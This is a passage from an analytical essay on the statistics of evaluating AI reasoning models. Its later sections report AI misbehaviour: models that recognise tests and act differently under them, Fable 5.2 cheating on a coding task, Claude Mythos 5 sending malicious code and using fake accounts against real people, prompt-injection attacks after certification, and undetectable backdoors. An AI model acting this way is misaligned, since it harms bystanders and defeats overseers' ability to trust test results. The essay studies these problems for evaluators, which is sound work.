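Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that writes one may only be recalling it. They compare tool use to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand. They are measuring the ability to carry out a long procedure without a mistake, while their critics are measuring the ability to solve the problem by any available means. Both could reasonably be called reasoning, but someone whose model can run code will mostly care about the second.

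The paper also gave averages without confidence intervals, as Khan and colleagues noted. With 20 successes in 25 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 61% to 91%, and even if all 25 runs fail, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. Two of the reported accuracies, 18.2% and 44.1%, are not multiples of 4%, so they cannot come from exactly 25 runs. The standard Tower of Hanoi has only one puzzle for each number of disks, so the 25 runs at each size repeat a single question.

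### How small errors produce a collapse

A long solution can fail even if the model rarely makes a mistake. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect n-disk solution is

P(success) = p^(2ⁿ − 1).

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model with the same accuracy on every move will go from near-certain success to near-certain failure after a few more disks are added.

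| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | below 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A collapse alone therefore does not show that the model has lost an ability it had on smaller puzzles. Khan and colleagues make this argument. It also explains why including the algorithm in the prompt might not help, since a model can know the right procedure and still make mistakes in carrying it out.

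Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It failed at 8 disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with normal sampling. This is weak evidence against the explanation that errors accumulate, because the most likely token can still be wrong. Repeated runs at temperature zero also tend to produce the same answer, so 25 of them may provide little more evidence than a single attempt, which a model with an 18% success rate would fail 82% of the time.

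Their data on first mistakes are a better argument against a constant error rate. If the first mistake on the larger puzzle comes at around move 50 on average, the error rate is about 2% per move. At that rate a model would solve the 5-disk puzzle only 53% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzle, even in the early moves, possibly because a model can write out and check a short list of moves before answering, but not a long one.

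Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly. They propose that small errors in the model's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant parts of the earlier text, build up over a long task. The model writes a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, they derive

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

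where r reflects the amount of noise, q is the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this version with a constant error rate, after setting both to match R1's 18.2% at 8 disks.

| Disks | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
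| 5 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 7 | 43% | 56% |
| 8 | 18% | 18% |
| 9 | 3% | 5% |

When noise accumulates, a model can solve the 5-disk puzzle almost every time and the 9-disk puzzle almost never, even though it works the same way on both. The table only illustrates the formula, since it uses a single data point. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three reasoning models and eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the data closely but deviated in some cases and failed completely in one.

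Accumulating errors cannot easily explain the differences between puzzles. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, yet consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that take about ten. At R1's implied accuracy of 99.3% per move on the Tower of Hanoi, a model would complete an 11-move puzzle 93% of the time. The River Crossing failures are therefore better evidence of a real limitation than the more famous collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen points out that each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions may be rarer in the training data. We cannot tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right.

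### Later models

Without tools, newer models still fail on large puzzles, but often at larger sizes than older models did. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were still accurate at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but did best on logical satisfiability problems and stayed accurate to a higher level of Checker Jumping than the other models. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. Because the models' rankings differ so much between puzzles, a result on one puzzle is a poor guide to reasoning in general.

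Utsho and colleagues assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grow, and that an abrupt collapse is a sign of brittle shortcuts. But their own paper contains the formula for compounding errors, which predicts an abrupt collapse even for a model that uses the right method and occasionally slips. They also count an answer as a collapse if the model does not finish it within the token limit, and they did not raise that limit for harder puzzles, so the objection about output length still applies.

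*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in two more recent models, which it calls Sol and Opus, on problems built from circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, Sol solved 10 out of 10 problems at depth 15 and Opus solved 6 out of 10, and both did worse on deeper circuits. Letting them write and run code prevented much of the decline. Ten problems are too few to rank the two models, since the interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 31% to 83%. The benefit from code suggests that much of the difficulty is in carrying out long calculations without a mistake.

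### GSM-Symbolic and the right null hypothesis

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an earlier Apple paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred a lack of reasoning from much smaller drops in accuracy. They turned 100 grade-school math problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. They then tested 25 models, most of them small, on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. Scores varied from set to set and were usually lower than on the original problems. The researchers concluded that language models "are not performing formal reasoning".

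ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* re-analyzed the published results by calculating how much the scores would vary by chance if a model had a fixed probability of solving each problem. For a model with 74% accuracy, the standard deviation on 100 problems would be 4.4 points. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 74% on the original problems and from about 69% to 81% across the 50 sets. This range is narrower than the calculation predicts, probably because every set used the same templates. The variation would be surprising only if models never made arithmetic mistakes.

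Mirzadeh and colleagues had noted that the original score was often more than one standard deviation from the average on the new sets. That is a weak criterion, because a normally distributed score is that far from its average 32% of the time. The re-analysis instead tested the null hypothesis that a model is equally likely to solve the old and new problems. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, rejected this hypothesis at the 5% level for four of the 25 models. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the new problems, and Llama3-8b did better. Chance alone would produce at most 1.25 such results on average in 25 tests.

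For the other 21 models, the test was too small to rule out a real drop. With only 100 original problems, it could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 points for a model with 80% accuracy. Comparing scores template by template would have been more sensitive, but the results for individual problems were not public.

The re-analysis also tested for a general trend in two groups of seven models, with only one model per family in each group to avoid counting closely related models twice. A signed-rank test, which considers both the direction and the relative size of each model's change, gave two-sided p-values of 0.047 and 0.078. This is weak evidence of a decline, and it may be even weaker because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model's score would tend to drop.

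There is some evidence that the original problems had easier arithmetic. In the template that the paper printed, the original problem involved 62 toys, but the new versions used between 100 and 500. An ICLR blog post measured how often two small models made mistakes in addition, and used the results to predict their accuracy on the template's three calculations. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted accuracy was 82.1% with the paper's number ranges and 86.6% with ranges that include the original numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points on the whole test. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. These predictions cover one template, so arithmetic may explain much less of the drop on others.

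Equal accuracy is the right null hypothesis for testing whether scores fell. To test whether the models can reason, the null hypothesis should instead be that the model plans each solution as well as before and makes arithmetic mistakes at its usual rate for numbers of that size. A drop would then be evidence against its reasoning only if it were larger than those arithmetic mistakes alone would cause.

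The same applies to the harder versions of GSM-Symbolic, which add one or two clauses to each problem. Accuracy fell and scores became more variable, which the paper interpreted as a sign that pattern matching had become harder. But extra clauses also require extra arithmetic, and the variance of a right-or-wrong mark is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, so it rises as accuracy falls toward 50%. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems is 3.0 points at 90% accuracy and 4.6 points at 70%.

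One result held up, the one for the NoOp version, which adds a statement that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. All 25 models did significantly worse on it than on the original problems, and the two-sided p-value for both groups of seven was 0.016, the lowest possible with seven models. Harder arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because the correct solution needs no extra calculations. The models may have been bad at judging relevance, or they may have applied the rule, as many schoolchildren would, that every number in a word problem matters. Adding a warning that some information may be irrelevant would help separate these explanations.

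### Right answers from unsound reasoning

The opposite mistake is to treat a correct answer as proof of sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 60% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will score 70%, and one in seven of its right answers will be a guess.

*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) looked for answers that differed from the conclusion of the model's reasoning text. It ran new college-level questions and word puzzles four times each and used GPT-4.1-mini to examine the reasoning. The table gives some of the results.

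| Model | Answer differs, college questions | Answer differs, word puzzles | Reasoning indicates a guess, word puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 1.2% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 14.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (original version) | 0.6% | 10.1% | 75.9% |

On one puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly, but the summary of its reasoning never mentioned that answer and ended with a wrong one. The summary also described testing candidate solutions with a program, which the model could not run. An evaluator who saw only that the answer was correct would have counted this as successful reasoning.

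These percentages include wrong answers as well as right ones, so they do not measure how often a correct answer followed unsound reasoning. There were only about 20 word puzzles, and even if all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Gemini's 14.9% would be about 8% to 25%. The Gemini figures also rely on summaries of the reasoning, and the grading model can make mistakes.

Marking the whole argument is stricter than marking only the final answer. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points and the other models less than 5%, although some of them did well in contests where only the final answer is marked. Those scores are now out of date, since AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs that settle major open problems.

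A computer-checked proof removes most of the doubt about whether an argument is sound, because a program verifies that every step follows from the ones before. People must still check that the formal statement matches the problem they care about. The proof is valid however the system found it, so it has excellent construct validity as evidence that the system can produce a correct proof. It does not show how often the system succeeds, or whether it reasons equally well about questions that nobody can formalize.

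### What the reasoning text adds

Reading the reasoning text can reveal mistakes that don't show in the final mark. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried before answering. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to find correct solutions late, and on the hardest it found none. In one River Crossing attempt, the model rejected a legal move in its reasoning text because it misapplied the rule about rival agents. This suggests a specific problem with applying that rule, which an evaluator could test by rewording the rule.

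The text may still not reveal the computation that produced the answer, because a language model computes each token through many internal operations that it does not write down. It can produce an answer for one reason and write out another. *FlagEval Findings Report* lists this unfaithful reasoning among the known problems of these models. It also cites a study in which people could not reliably tell which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced later ones. An argument that reads well is therefore evidence that the model can produce a good argument, but weaker evidence that the argument caused the answer.

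A black-box evaluator can partly test whether a model's reasoning text reports what caused its answer. One way is to ask the same questions with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model chooses that answer much more often with the hint, the hint influenced it. If the reasoning text then presents the answer as independently calculated, it omits part of the cause. When the developer returns only a summary of the reasoning, the omission may have been introduced by the summary.

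### Designs that support stronger claims

An evaluator can make a stronger claim about reasoning by changing one feature of a question at a time and working out what each possible explanation of the model's results predicts. Suppose a model does worse on new versions of familiar word problems. The table gives the expected result of three changes under three simple explanations for the drop.

| Explanation | New numbers | New numbers, with a calculator | New wording, same numbers |
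|---|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic is harder | Drop | Little or no drop | Little or no drop |
| The model memorized the answers | Drop | Drop | Little or no drop |
| The model relies on familiar wording | Little or no drop | Little or no drop | Drop |

Several explanations may be partly true, so how much the scores drop matters as well as whether they drop. Each comparison should use the same underlying problems so that the evaluator can pair the scores.

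The versions must also match in difficulty apart from the feature under study. New numbers should have as many digits and carries as the old ones, and an irrelevant statement should be compared with a neutral statement of the same length, because added text of any kind might lower the score. Every puzzle must be solvable. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi because it is solvable at every size.

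Instructions need the same care. Shojaee and colleagues described their algorithm experiment as a test of carrying out prescribed steps. That description fits the Tower of Hanoi, but the algorithm they gave for Checker Jumping was a general search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution. *LEAD* (2026) instead gives the optimal strategy for both puzzles, which makes it a more direct test of execution.

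*LEAD* also grades individual steps. The model has to write the state of the puzzle after every move, so the evaluator can tell whether it chose the wrong move or recorded the result of a right one incorrectly. In another condition, the model sees only the current state and makes a single move. If it gets 99.9% of these isolated moves right, and errors in the full puzzle are independent and occur at the same rate, it would solve the 8-disk puzzle 77% of the time. A success rate near 77% on the full puzzle would suggest that occasional slips explain the failures, while a rate of 20% would suggest that something about long solutions makes each move harder.

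The evaluator should write down such predictions before running the full puzzles, including the result that would count against each explanation. The predictions also help in choosing the puzzle size. In the earlier example, the constant error rate predicts 3% success at 9 disks and the accumulating noise predicts 5%, so more than a thousand runs would be needed to distinguish them. At 5 disks, they predict 81% and nearly 100%. If the model solved the 5-disk puzzle in 25 out of 25 runs, the constant error rate would be very hard to defend, because it would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

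## Inferring behaviour in use from behaviour under test

When an evaluator reports that a model fails on 1% of test questions, readers usually expect it to fail about 1% of the time in use. This assumes that the inputs in the test and the inputs in use are random draws from the same distribution, and that the same model answers both. If s(x) is the model's expected score on input x, then

score under test = Σ P_test(x) s(x), score in use = Σ P_use(x) s(x).

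P_use differs from P_test if users ask questions unlike those in the test, or if some users look for inputs that make the model fail. The function s changes if the provider replaces the model, or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The standard error does not account for any of these differences.

### When the inputs differ

An evaluator who knows how the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix under test can correct for the difference by weighting each test input x by P_use(x)/P_test(x), as in a stratified sample. Suppose a model gets 95% of 800 short questions right and 70% of 200 questions about long documents, for a score of 90%. If 60% of requests in use are about long documents and the rest are short questions, the model's expected accuracy in use is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. The standard error rises from 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, because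 the weighted estimate depends mostly on the 200 long-document questions.

Reweighting fails for inputs that the test never included, because calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. Suppose another 5% of requests are in a language missing from the test, and the 80% applies to all the others. The overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 81%, and testing more questions of the kinds already covered would not narrow that range. The gap is much more serious for rare failures. If a test shows that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 on the inputs it covers, but 2% of use falls outside them, the overall rate could be as high as 2.1%.

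The correction also assumes that test inputs and real inputs of the same kind are alike. Real long documents may be longer or messier than those in the test, so the 70% may be wrong for them. An evaluator with access to real requests can check whether people or a simple classifier can tell them apart from test inputs of the same kind. If they can do so easily, the inputs differ in some way that the categories don't capture. The difference may not affect accuracy, but it could help the model recognize that it is being tested.

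### Users who search for failures

Testing a model on a random sample of ordinary requests is a poor way to predict how it will behave when a user is trying to make it fail. Suppose the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of the prompts that people might write. A test of 3,000 random prompts would find no failures about 74% of the time. Someone who tries 100 new prompts a day for a year, even without any skill, has a 97% chance of finding at least one that makes the model fail. If that person posts the prompt online and copies of it grow to 1% of all requests, the failure rate will rise to about 1%, a hundred times the original figure, although the model has not changed.

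An attacker can also wait until the test is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* proves how much harm this can do. The evaluator watches a system for a series of tasks and issues a certificate once there is enough evidence that violations are rare. The attacker is someone who can tamper with what the system sees, for example by planting instructions in a document that an AI agent reads. The theorem assumes that

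- while the attacker does nothing, everything the evaluator observes has the same distribution as for a system without an attacker;
- the attacker can see that the evaluator has issued the certificate;
- the evaluator cannot withdraw the certificate and stops inspecting the system;
- the attacker can still tamper with the system afterwards.

Let p be the violation rate without tampering and v the rate with it. If the evaluator certifies an untampered system with probability at least 1 − γ, and the certificate permits H further tasks, an attacker who waits can cause on average at least

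H (v − p)(1 − γ)

extra violations. With p = 0, v = 50%, γ = 5% and 1,000 tasks, that is 475. The formula contains nothing about the statistical test, so a stricter or longer one does not help unless it also certifies fewer sound systems. The certificate was still correct about the period it covered. The paper compares this to the software that some car makers used to cheat in emissions tests.

In one experiment, language models controlled simulated robots, and the attacker began to suppress collision warnings once the certificate appeared. The robots then received commands to move too close together in 34 of 36 episodes, compared with 6 of 36 when the controller refused to attack. The certificate required only three clean episodes and ruled out only violation rates of 88% or more. The effect was weaker in a second robot task, with violations in 14 of 31 episodes.

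The evidence from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for AI agents that use tools, is better because it includes randomized controls. The experiment continued each of 48 certified histories twice, once with tampering and once without. Violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with tampering and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini. A newer model might resist the planted instructions better, which would lower v but not change the theorem.

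A further experiment dropped the assumption that the attacker can see the certificate. A language model in the attacker's role received only a noisy signal, which read "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, the model put the probability that it was past certification at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It also caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks, compared with 1.41 for an attacker with a meaningless signal. The result on violations is less secure because some outcomes were missing, and the difference was no longer significant under the most pessimistic assumption about them.

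Monitoring the system during use does help. The paper describes a monitor that counts violations and shuts the system down permanently when they become too frequent. If the tolerated violation rate is 16.8% and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no attacker can cause more than about 76 violations above the tolerated number in 1,000 tasks, or about 260 in 10,000. In the AgentDojo environment, monitoring reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per deployment of 24 tasks. Much of this reduction came from stopping early, since the average deployment then completed only about 12 tasks, but violations per task also fell, from 0.50 to 0.31. The method requires a reliable way to tell whether each task involved a violation, which is easy in a simulation but often hard in use. It also does not protect against a single catastrophic failure.

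### When the model behind the interface changes

An evaluator tests whatever model the provider's interface returns that day. The provider may later update it, compress it to save money or send some requests to a cheaper model, possibly under the same name. Detecting such changes by repeating an accuracy test can require many questions. To detect a fall from 80% to 78% with 80% power, the evaluator would need about 6,500 independent questions for each version.

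A *two-sample test* on the outputs looks for any change in the distribution of answers, whether or not it affects accuracy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such tests for language models in *Model Equality Testing*. The evaluator collects several answers to each prompt from the model now and from a reference version, chooses a measure of similarity between two texts, such as the number of positions at which they have the same character, and calculates

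difference = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

The test adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. Suppose the reference version answers a question with 7 in 80% of runs and 8 in the rest, while the current version answers 7 in 60% and 8 in the rest. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, the result is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. To get a p-value, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and calculates how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the original.

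Short answers to a single question provide little information. Detecting the change from 80% to 60% would take about 80 answers from each version, so these tests combine many prompts and work best on longer texts. Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes, with an average of 10 samples per prompt. They then found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models returned answers with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

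The developers of most leading reasoning models don't publish the weights, so an outside evaluator's only reference is an earlier batch of answers from the same interface. The test can then detect a change since that batch, but it can't show whether the provider was already serving a different model. A significant result doesn't mean the model got worse, since a change in formatting alone can produce one. A negative result applies only to the tested prompts, and even on those the test misses some real changes. Running the test daily at the 5% level also produces about 18 false alarms a year on average.

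### When the model recognizes the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, even if neither the model nor the inputs change. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). This is a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the government.

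Let f be the failure rate over the whole test and c the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. If the model never fails when it is suspicious, all the failures fall in the other runs, and the failure rate there is

f / (1 − c).

With f = 0.1% and c = 96%, f/(1 − c) is 0.1%/0.04 = 2.5%. If the model never suspected a test in use, it would then fail 25,000 times in a million uses, instead of the 1,000 expected from the test score. The 2.5% is the worst case consistent with those two figures. It is the test failure rate multiplied by 1/(1 − c), which is 2 if the model is suspicious in half of the tests and 100 if it is suspicious in 99% of them. Models may also suspect a test in real use. If a model does so in a share u of uses and never fails in those, the overall failure rate falls to f(1 − u)/(1 − c).

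A test without failures also provides weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. With no failures in 3,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the model suspected a test in all but 120 of those runs, the limit on its failure rate when it has no such suspicion is about 2.5%.

AISI's 96% cannot go directly into this formula as c, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, and because the figure comes from a single test of one model. A model may also recognize a test without writing this down. AISI found that recent models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without written working, and are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Runs without written suspicion are also not a random sample of the test's runs, since they may involve simpler or more natural tasks.

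A model's suspicion that it is being tested could raise or lower its failure rate. It might behave better because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. The second possibility came up after an incident in July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

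AISI (2026) replayed this scenario in a simulation and found that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full study, reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The belief that nobody was real therefore does not seem to explain the attacks, although the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

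Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing the test.

An evaluator can measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by giving the model a hint on a random half of the runs. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, using a programming task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate was 57% without the sentence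 and 53% with it.

peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers only one task and one hint. If it holds, the 34% may still understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, because the model may have recognized the test in some runs without the hint. If it did so in half of them and cheated in 7% of those, its cheating rate in the other half would be 61%. Tests built from records of real tasks should be harder to recognize, but only if the tools, files and responses in the test also look real.

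### What tests can refute and what they can verify

Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) show in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* that, even without these practical problems, no amount of testing could prove that a model meets one kind of requirement, which they call a prohibition. They treat a system as the set of behaviors it can exhibit, for example all the pairs of an input and a possible output. A *prohibition* excludes certain behaviors from the set, so removing behaviors cannot violate it. An *obligation* requires the set to include certain behaviors, so adding behaviors cannot violate it. They prove that black-box tests can refute only prohibitions and can verify only obligations, apart from trivial requirements that every system or no system meets.

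| Requirement | One observation can | No number of tests can |
|---|---|---|
| It never reveals another customer's data | Refute it | Verify it |
| It is able to prove this theorem | Verify it | Refute it |
| It is able to solve this problem and never gives a wrong solution | Refute it, by showing a wrong solution | Verify it |

The proof assumes that the evaluator knows nothing about the system except the behaviors it has shown. Any set of observations could then also have come from a system with other behaviors that have not yet appeared. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, because programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. Torabi Dashti and Basin's result is stronger because it holds even with infinitely many tests. A system that chooses its outputs at random might always do something new with an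 input it has already seen.

Reasoning models are this kind of system. If the evaluator knew from another source that a model always gave the same answer to the same input, one test would show what it does with that input. But black-box tests cannot establish that a model is this consistent either.

The theorem concerns certainty, so it does not contradict the confidence intervals in earlier sections. If the tests are drawn at random from actual use, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that a model reveals private data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, but cannot conclude that it never does.

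A dishonest trainer can even design a model so that testing will not find its forbidden behavior, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when the input contains a secret trigger. In the paper's construction, the trainer adds a check for a digital signature to an ordinary classifier. If the input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it gives its usual answer. Without the trainer's secret key, an evaluator would have to guess a valid signature, and a random guess at 128 bits succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

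This theorem assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, and that the evaluator has realistic computing power and sees only outputs. The backdoored classifier then has the same test accuracy as the clean one, and no feasible set of queries will reveal an input on which they differ. The theorem therefore rules out a general method for finding backdoors through queries, whatever the sample size, though it gives no reason to think that any reasoning model on sale has such a backdoor.

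### Testing one model and judging its training method

Developers often claim that a training method has some effect, such as producing models that refuse dangerous requests, but their evidence is usually a test of one model trained that way. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that evaluating a method is a very different problem from evaluating one model it produced. A finished model is easy to test if there are enough fresh questions, but judging the method requires estimating the average error rate of all the models it might have produced from other training data and random seeds.

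They consider an evaluator who has N data points, can run the training method as often as desired, and wants to show that models trained on n data points have an average error rate below a threshold τ. Suppose that the method is in fact perfect, that a model could in principle be wrong every time, and that the evaluator uses a 5% significance level. For large N, the power of any valid test is then at most about

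0.05 × (1 / (1 − τ))^(N/n).

With a threshold of 50%, the power cannot exceed about 10% if the evaluator has as much data as each model is trained on, 20% with twice as much, and 80% with four times as much. With a threshold of 10%, the evaluator needs about 28 times as much before the limit on power reaches 100%.

The same number, 28, appears when an evaluator tests a system on independent questions to rule out a failure rate of 10%. The numbers match because, for this purpose, each model trained on separate data counts as one trial. Luo and Barber show that a very simple test comes close to the best possible power, so cleverer ways of reusing the data gain almost nothing. In this test, the evaluator splits the data into separate batches, trains a model on each, and tests each model on one further data point.

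The result assumes that scores are bounded, that there are infinitely many possible data points, and that the test must keep its 5% error rate for every training method and every distribution of data. If errors can be arbitrarily large, no such test does better than chance. An evaluator can avoid the limit by assuming that the training method is stable, meaning that removing one data point hardly changes the resulting model, but the assumption must be so strong that all the models the method produces have nearly the same error rate. Under any weaker stability assumption, the limit does not change.

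The theorem is about models trained on independent examples of the task they will perform, so it applies to reasoning models only by analogy, but the analogy matters for the comparisons in earlier sections. If a developer trains one model with a new method and one with an old method, a paired test on thousands of questions can show that the first model is better. It is weak evidence that the new method is better, because it covers only one training run with each method. For the same reason, a good result for this year's model is weak evidence about next year's, even if the developer says the method has not changed.

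### Learning from models whose properties are known

Black-box tests can reveal more about a model if the evaluator also has other models whose hidden properties are known. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, describe the following procedure:

1. Put the same questions to all the models, including the unknown one.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
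3. Measure how much each pair of models differs across the questions, and place the models on a map so that similar ones are close together.
4. Train a classifier on the models with known properties, and apply it to the position of the unknown one.

Some questions are useless because they do not bring out the difference. Suppose models with and without the property differ in r independent respects, and a randomly chosen question has probability ρ of revealing nothing about any particular one. The chance that even the best classifier does no better than guessing is then at most

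r × ρᵐ + γ(n),

where m is the number of questions and γ(n) is a term that shrinks to zero as the number of known models, n, grows. If there is one relevant difference and 70% of questions miss it, ten questions leave a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, that all of them missed it.

Helm and colleagues used classifiers to detect whether the training data of small models had included political questions, whether a hidden instruction told a model to favor natural remedies, and whether a company chatbot had access to restricted documents. With ten well-chosen questions and 80 chatbots whose access was already known, the classifier made almost no errors on the third task. In all three tasks, even questions that seemed irrelevant gave better results than guessing.

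The theorem assumes that the two groups are equally common, that the unknown model comes from the same population as the known ones, and that the property leaves some trace in the answers. The experiments met the second condition because all the models in each task were variants of one small model. A new reasoning model from another company may differ from the known models in so many other ways that the map is useless. Asking more questions cannot make up for having too few known models. In a simulation with ten relevant differences, which allow 1,024 combinations, 100 known models were not enough to do better than guessing.

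Helm and colleagues conclude that a model in the context of such a collection is "not fully black" but gray. This is true for properties that somebody can install in many models and that affect ordinary answers. A backdoor with a cryptographic trigger does not qualify, because it leaves ordinary answers unchanged. And nobody has a collection of leading reasoning models known to behave well in tests and badly in use.

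### What access to internals and training records adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than a model's answers. With access to the weights and activations, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input make a failure more likely, instead of trying prompts blindly. They can also look for internal signs of particular knowledge, and train the model a little further to see whether it still has abilities it normally refuses to use. Access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results lets an auditor check for problems that no experiment on the finished model would reveal. Casper and colleagues add that developers can provide much of this access on secure premises or through special interfaces, without handing over the weights.

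The table applies their argument to the problems in this section and to contamination.

| Problem | What further access can add | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs differ | Records of real requests | Future kinds of use |
| Model changes | A fingerprint of the weights and a log of updates | Whether every request reaches that model |
| Contamination | A search of the training data | Reworded copies that the search misses |
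| Test recognition | Signs of recognition that the model does not write down | How the model behaves without it |
| Backdoors | Inspection of the weights and the training process | Backdoors that are undetectable even in the weights |
| Claims about a training method | Results of other training runs | Too few runs at full scale |

A proof supports the caution in the fifth row. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has the weights and training data, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. Their proof covers models trained by one specific method, which is much simpler than the training of a language model.

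Evidence from a model's internal states can indicate that it recognised a test without showing how this changed its behaviour. Anthropic gave an automated investigator tools for reading Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped one of Mythos's choices. Black-box testing cannot provide this kind of evidence. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot use the 43% to correct a failure rate. An experiment like peralice's addresses the size and direction of the effect more directly, and it needs no access to internals.

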